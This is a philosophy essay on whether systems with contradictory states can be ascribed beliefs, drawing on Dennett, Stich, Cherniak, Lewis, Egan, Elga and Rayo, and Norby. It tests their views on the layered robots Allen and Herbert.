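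Contradictory beliefs are a serious problem for the intentional stance, because under Dennett's recipe we ascribe to a system the beliefs it ought to have, and presumably nothing ought to believe both p and not-p. So either the stance doesn't apply to Allen at the wall, or a system can be rational without being fully consistent, or the robot's beliefs don't form a single set.

### Stich's objection and Dennett's reply

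People are inconsistent too, and Stich thinks this is devastating for Dennett's account of belief. One of his examples is an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Another is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little change, and the customer's first thought is that the boy isn't yet good at sums.

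We explain both mistakes by saying what someone believed and how his reasoning went wrong. If belief required ideal rationality, these explanations and much of psychology would make no sense, because an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Stich writes in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that experimenters' findings about human reasoning would have appalled Aristotle, who thought of man as the rational animal.

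Dennett had already resisted the obvious remedy, which is to allow believers a certain amount of error. In a passage that Stich quotes, he compared it to adding a rule to chess that any game with no more than k illegal moves counts as legal.

Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, replied that by rationality he didn't mean perfect consistency or believing every consequence of one's beliefs. He also reexamined the lemonade stand example, in which a glass costs 12 cents and the boy gives a dime and a penny as change from a quarter. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised and to hand over two more cents, because he believed he had given the right change and doesn't want to cheat. But it is hard to say which belief produced the mistake, since he would deny both that 25 minus 12 is 11 and that a dime and a penny make 13 cents. For Dennett, beliefs and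 desires make sense of what the boy does before and after the slip, but the slip itself has to be explained from the design stance.

This fits Allen quite well. The belief that there is a way through explains why it drives up to the wall, and the balance of forces explains why it stops.

The reply is less convincing when applied to people, because we often predict slips in mental terms. A chess player may predict that her opponent will forget about her knight once she moves her queen. Dennett accepts that we make such predictions, but he treats them as rough generalisations that a rigorous science would restate in terms of design.

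Stich prefers the view that we compare other people with ourselves rather than with an ideal. We readily ascribe beliefs to someone whose mistakes we can imagine making, but hesitate when the mistakes are incomprehensible. We also hesitate to call a state the belief that p if it leads to very different inferences from our own belief that p. On this view, "Allen believes the way is open" is doubtful even when Allen is nowhere near a wall, because the robot doesn't draw the conclusions a person would draw from that belief.

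### Minimal rationality

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argues that to have beliefs, an agent must do some, but not necessarily all, of the things that seem sensible given its beliefs and desires. It must also make some of the useful inferences and, when its beliefs become inconsistent, sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies.

One argument for this lower standard is that nobody could meet the higher one. The most direct way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to write out a truth table, with a row for every combination of true and false. For beliefs involving 60 basic statements, far fewer than a person has opinions about, the table has 2⁶⁰ rows, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion rows per second would need about 36 years. Faster methods exist for many cases, but no known method is fast in all of them.

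Cherniak doesn't say how many inconsistencies a believer must remove. This avoids the arbitrary number in Dennett's chess rule, but it also makes the standard hard to fail. The standard can still separate some robots from others. In both Toto and Amir's robot LiSA, an inconsistency can trigger its own removal. Toto compares the landmark it expects with the one it detects, and revises its map when it can't reach a goal. LiSA withdraws a default conclusion when a higher layer sends a fact that contradicts it.

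Allen also drops its goal at the wall, which ends the conflict, but it does so only because it has been idle. Allen therefore sometimes meets Cherniak's standard if only results count, but not if the inconsistency has to be the reason for the change.

### Believing p, believing not-p and believing both together

Someone can believe p and also believe not-p without believing the contradiction "p and not-p". To get from the two beliefs to the contradiction, we need a further principle, which philosophers call agglomeration. Writing B(p) for "she believes p", the step looks like this:

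1. B(p)
2. B(not-p)
3. Agglomeration: if B(p) and B(q), then B(p and q).
4. Therefore, B(p and not-p).

If people also believe whatever follows from any single thing they believe, then line 4 means that she believes everything, because everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. But nobody with inconsistent beliefs believes everything. If we want to say that some people have inconsistent beliefs, we should drop the principle of agglomeration, at least for a person's beliefs taken as a whole.

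We can keep the principle about single beliefs. Someone who believes that a door is open can also believe that the door is open or the box is in room R1. But to conclude that the box is in R1, she would have to combine this with her contradictory belief that the door is not open. The short proof that caused trouble for Shakey therefore fails at its last line if Shakey never combines the two beliefs.

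Another argument against agglomeration involves no flat contradiction. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, describes Anna, who has written a history book and believes each of its claims after years of study. She also knows she is fallible, so she has reason to believe the book contains an error. Philosophers often conclude that rational beliefs can be jointly inconsistent, although Lai disputes this.

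Even if the usual conclusion is right, it doesn't apply to Allen at the wall. Each of Anna's claims can be very probable on her evidence even if it is not very probable that all of them are true. But the probabilities of p and not-p always add to 1, so p and not-p can't both be very probable on the same evidence. A system that acts confidently on both must be using different information at different times or for different purposes.

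### Lewis's street and railway

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis gives an example of inconsistent beliefs from his own life in Princeton. He once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway tracks ran roughly north–south, and that the street and the tracks were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs couldn't all be true.

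Lewis's explanation is that his beliefs were fragmented. On this view, a mind can hold several separate bodies of belief, each of them consistent, and use them in different circumstances. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, fills in how Lewis might have behaved:

| Where Lewis is | Where he points for north | Nassau Street | Railway tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | At right angles to the street | East–west | East–west |
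| On the train | Along the tracks | North–south | North–south |

The last two columns show the layout that would make his behaviour sensible, and each row describes a town that could exist. Both fragments include the belief that the street and the tracks are parallel, so he always walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other. Neither fragment contains all three beliefs, so he never believes the town has an impossible layout.

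Egan argues that ascribing one inconsistent set of beliefs to Lewis wouldn't explain what he does, though it might seem simpler. It is hard to say how someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible would act, but he might give up or choose directions at random. Lewis points confidently in one direction on the street and confidently in another on the train. To predict this, we need two consistent sets of beliefs and some information about when he uses each.

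Egan doesn't think fragmentation is always a defect. A driver in Baltimore doesn't need to recall everything she knows about New Brunswick. Fragmentation becomes a problem when she fails to use beliefs that her task requires. For example, a friend of Egan's was watching television when a storm cut the power, and he went upstairs to check his email on a computer that he knew also needed mains electricity. Stich's astronaut makes the same kind of mistake.

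### Beliefs indexed to a task

Which fragment someone uses can depend on the task as well as the place. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) imagine a witness who always picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups. When she works with a sketch artist, she confidently describes a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both believe that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't, so this description doesn't distinguish them or predict whom either will pick at the next line-up.

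Elga and Rayo therefore use an "access table" to describe a mind. Each row pairs a kind of choice, such as recognising the culprit by sight, with the information available for making it. They use it to predict that a person will do whatever best satisfies her desires given the information in the relevant row, even if that information is false. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they give each kind of choice its own set of probabilities, so the first witness could be 90 percent sure that the culprit had a beard when viewing a line-up and 10 percent sure when helping with a sketch.

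One real case is a patient with brain damage who can't say how a slot is oriented or turn a card to match it. When someone asks her to post the card through the slot, she turns it correctly as she reaches out. Information about the slot's orientation is available to guide her hand when she posts the card, but not when she tries to match the slot's angle.

Two rows can also be in use at once. Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a chess expert plays brilliantly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. We need one set of beliefs to explain his moves and another to explain his advice, and both sets apply at the same time and place. This is important for Allen, whose layers also run at the same time.

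### Whether fragments explain anything

If we can add fragments freely, we can make them fit any behaviour, so nothing a robot does could show that we were wrong. Suppose a robot turns left, then right, then left again, at random. We could say that it wants to reach a door and has one fragment in which the door is on the left and another in which it is on the right. If the robot then drives straight ahead, we could add a third in which the door is straight ahead.

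Norby develops this into a general objection in *Against fragmentation*. In his example, a man called Magellan has Lewis's three beliefs about two streets in his own town. Magellan sometimes gives directions that fit his beliefs about which way each street runs, and sometimes directions that fit his belief that they are parallel. This divides the beliefs differently from Egan's version, where "parallel" belongs to both fragments. The beliefs are the same in both versions, so we can tell only from the behaviour how to divide them into fragments.

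Norby then asks what the theory adds to a description of the behaviour. On this theory, someone who believes p will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active. But "active" seems to mean only that the fragment is guiding what the person does. If so, the claim is trivial, because it amounts to saying that when she is disposed to act as if p is true, she is disposed to act as if p is true.

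A more modest claim is that believing p means acting as if p is true in *some* circumstances. This isn't trivial, but it also applies to people who don't believe p. Suppose someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, and so act as if the tooth were gold without believing it.

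Elga and Rayo reply to the worry about triviality by limiting how finely a table may divide a person's choices. It should have enough rows to capture most of her rational behaviour, but few enough to remain a systematic description. This is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern, since a table with a separate row for every movement would be no shorter than a record of the movements. The witness's two-row table predicts what she will do at line-ups she hasn't yet attended, while the random robot's table predicts nothing about its next turn.

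Egan mentions another possible limit, that fragments should correspond in some way to how the mind stores information. Norby doubts that fragments in humans could do this. Remembering something about octopuses needn't bring to mind what one knows about spiders, even though the same memory system probably stores both. According to the abstract of *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, fragments in theories of this kind risk being either too thin to explain much or incompatible with the empirical evidence.

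This second limit is easier to apply in a robot. Allen's wiring diagram shows which module uses the stored goal and which use the sonar map, so we can draw up the robot's table before it moves. That answers the charge that we are inventing fragments to fit the behaviour. It does not answer Norby's other point, that once we know when each piece of information guides action, we can say so without mentioning fragments. An engineer who has the wiring diagram would agree, though a visitor who doesn't have it might still find a two-row table useful.

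### Four verdicts on Allen and Herbert

We can compare four ways of ascribing beliefs, or refusing to, by applying them to two cases. In one, Allen stands still in front of the wall. In the other, someone hands a can to Herbert, the can-collecting robot.

| Verdict | Allen at the wall | Herbert handed a can |
|---|---|---|
| There are no beliefs | Two forces cancel | A broken beam closes the hand |
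| Each layer has its own beliefs | One layer believes the way is open, another that it is blocked | The hand's controller believes something is between the fingers, and the can finder has no belief about it |
| The robot's beliefs are indexed to activities | It believes "open" for reaching the goal and "blocked" for avoiding contact | It believes something is between its fingers for grasping, but not for finding cans |
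| The robot believes what the winning command presupposes | It has no belief about the way, because no command wins | It believes something is between its fingers |

The first verdict, that there are no beliefs, removes the contradiction, and an engineer who accepts it can still predict both robots from their wiring. But a visitor without the wiring diagram loses her quick way of predicting that Allen will go around her, and the verdict gives her no replacement. The conflict at the wall is also not enough to support the verdict, because Lewis's beliefs about Princeton conflicted too, and nobody would conclude that he had none.

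If each layer has its own beliefs, the stalemate is a conflict between two consistent believers. This view predicts that one layer will behave the same way when another is switched off. That is true of the lowest layer, which would make Allen back away from a nearby wall even without the later layers. It is false of the exploring layer, whose headings reach the wheels only through modules in the layers below. The view also has difficulty explaining Allen's detour round a person, which results from adding a pull and several pushes, because no layer acts on an assumption that makes sense of the whole detour. In Herbert, the believers are so simple that attributing beliefs to them is pointless, because "the hand closes when something breaks the beam" predicts just as much.

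Indexing the beliefs to activities works better for Herbert. It allows for the robot grasping a can that it never found, much as the patient can post a card through a slot whose angle she can't report. It also treats Herbert as a single believer, as a person handing it a can naturally would.

For Allen, this verdict correctly predicts that the robot will head for its goal in open space and retreat from a nearby wall when it has no goal. Ron can play well and advise badly because he moves the pieces with his hand and gives the advice with his mouth, but when Allen has a goal and is near a wall, its two activities use the same wheels at the same time. One row of Allen's table calls for driving forwards and another for retreating, but neither calls for standing still. We could add a third row for when both activities are under way, but then we would be making up fragments to fit the behaviour.

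Under the fourth verdict, we ascribe one belief at a time, so no contradiction arises. This works best when one message simply replaces another. If Pathplan's heading replaces a random one from Wander, it seems fair to say that Allen now believes there is a way to its goal. But control of a wire can change quickly. In the made-up sequence of messages to Turn, control passed between Runaway and Avoid four times in 0.28 seconds. Allen would have to change its mind just as often, although nothing in the room had moved.

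A deeper problem with inferring beliefs from the winning command is that the command that reaches the wheels is not a conclusion about the room, and sometimes it doesn't match what any layer assumes. This follows from a design feature that *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* counts as an advantage. The robot needn't decide early which goal to pursue, because every layer can work on its own goal and suppression later determines which one the robot pursues.

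The robot that averaged its layers' commands and headed towards a cabinet is an example. It turned 15 degrees left. If the left had been open, it should have turned the full 60 degrees towards its goal, and since the cabinet was there, it shouldn't have turned left at all. A belief that there was a gap 15 degrees to the left would justify the command, but no sensor detected such a gap and no layer acted as if there were one. Attributing that belief to the robot also wouldn't help us predict its next command, which depends on how both layers respond to their new readings.

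Blending doesn't always have this result. When Allen bears right to get round an obstacle, the command fits both the assumption that something solid is ahead and the assumption that there is a way round it. Under the fourth verdict, we could then ascribe both beliefs to Allen without contradiction. That verdict fails when the average is a compromise between commands that depend on incompatible assumptions about the world.

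None of the four verdicts lets us predict a robot's behavior as fully as its wiring does. Indexed beliefs predict it best when the robot's activities take turns or use different motors. When two activities compete for the same wheels, we can predict the result only if we know how the robot combines their commands, and no list of beliefs contains that information.

### Illusions that outlast knowledge

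Perhaps the conflict at the wall isn't between beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer after the viewer has measured both and found them equal. She doesn't have contradictory beliefs, because she believes only that the lines are equal and would bet on it. If a layer's assumption is like the way the lines look, Allen doesn't have contradictory beliefs either.

The comparison with a visual illusion fits Allen's lowest layer. Its runaway module keeps responding to close echoes whatever the exploring layer is doing, just as one line keeps looking longer whatever the viewer has learned. The comparison fits the exploring layer less well, because that layer's stored goal stays the same while new echoes come back from the wall. The illusion stops when the viewer closes her eyes, whereas Allen keeps steering towards its goal after the scan is over. In this respect the stored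 goal is more like a belief, although the robot can't use it to draw further conclusions.

Herbert's hand is closer to a case that Elga and Rayo take from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. A traveller borrows cash from a friend because she knows she has left her wallet at home, and then reaches for the wallet to put the cash in. Gendler calls the state behind the reach an "alief" to distinguish it from a belief. Elga and Rayo can list both actions in an access table, but they say the table doesn't settle whether the two come from the same kind of state.

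The line between perception and belief may also be less sharp than the illusion suggests. In *Seeing and believing* (2008), Egan argues that some minds would be better off fragmented even with unlimited processing power, because of how their perceptual systems form beliefs. If these systems sometimes produce false beliefs, fragmentation helps by keeping those beliefs from spreading and guiding too much behaviour. Allen's layers have a similar advantage, since a mistaken goal affects where the robot heads but not whether it stops for a person.

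Still, the viewer's belief that the lines are equal determines how she bets, however they look. By contrast, Allen at the wall adds the pull of the goal to the push of the echoes, and nothing in the robot treats either as misleading.

A designer could make Allen more like the viewer by adding a module that learns when the sonars tend to place goals behind walls. When the module recognised such a goal, it would inhibit Pathplan's output. Pathplan would still compute headings towards the far side of the wall, but the robot would no longer follow them.
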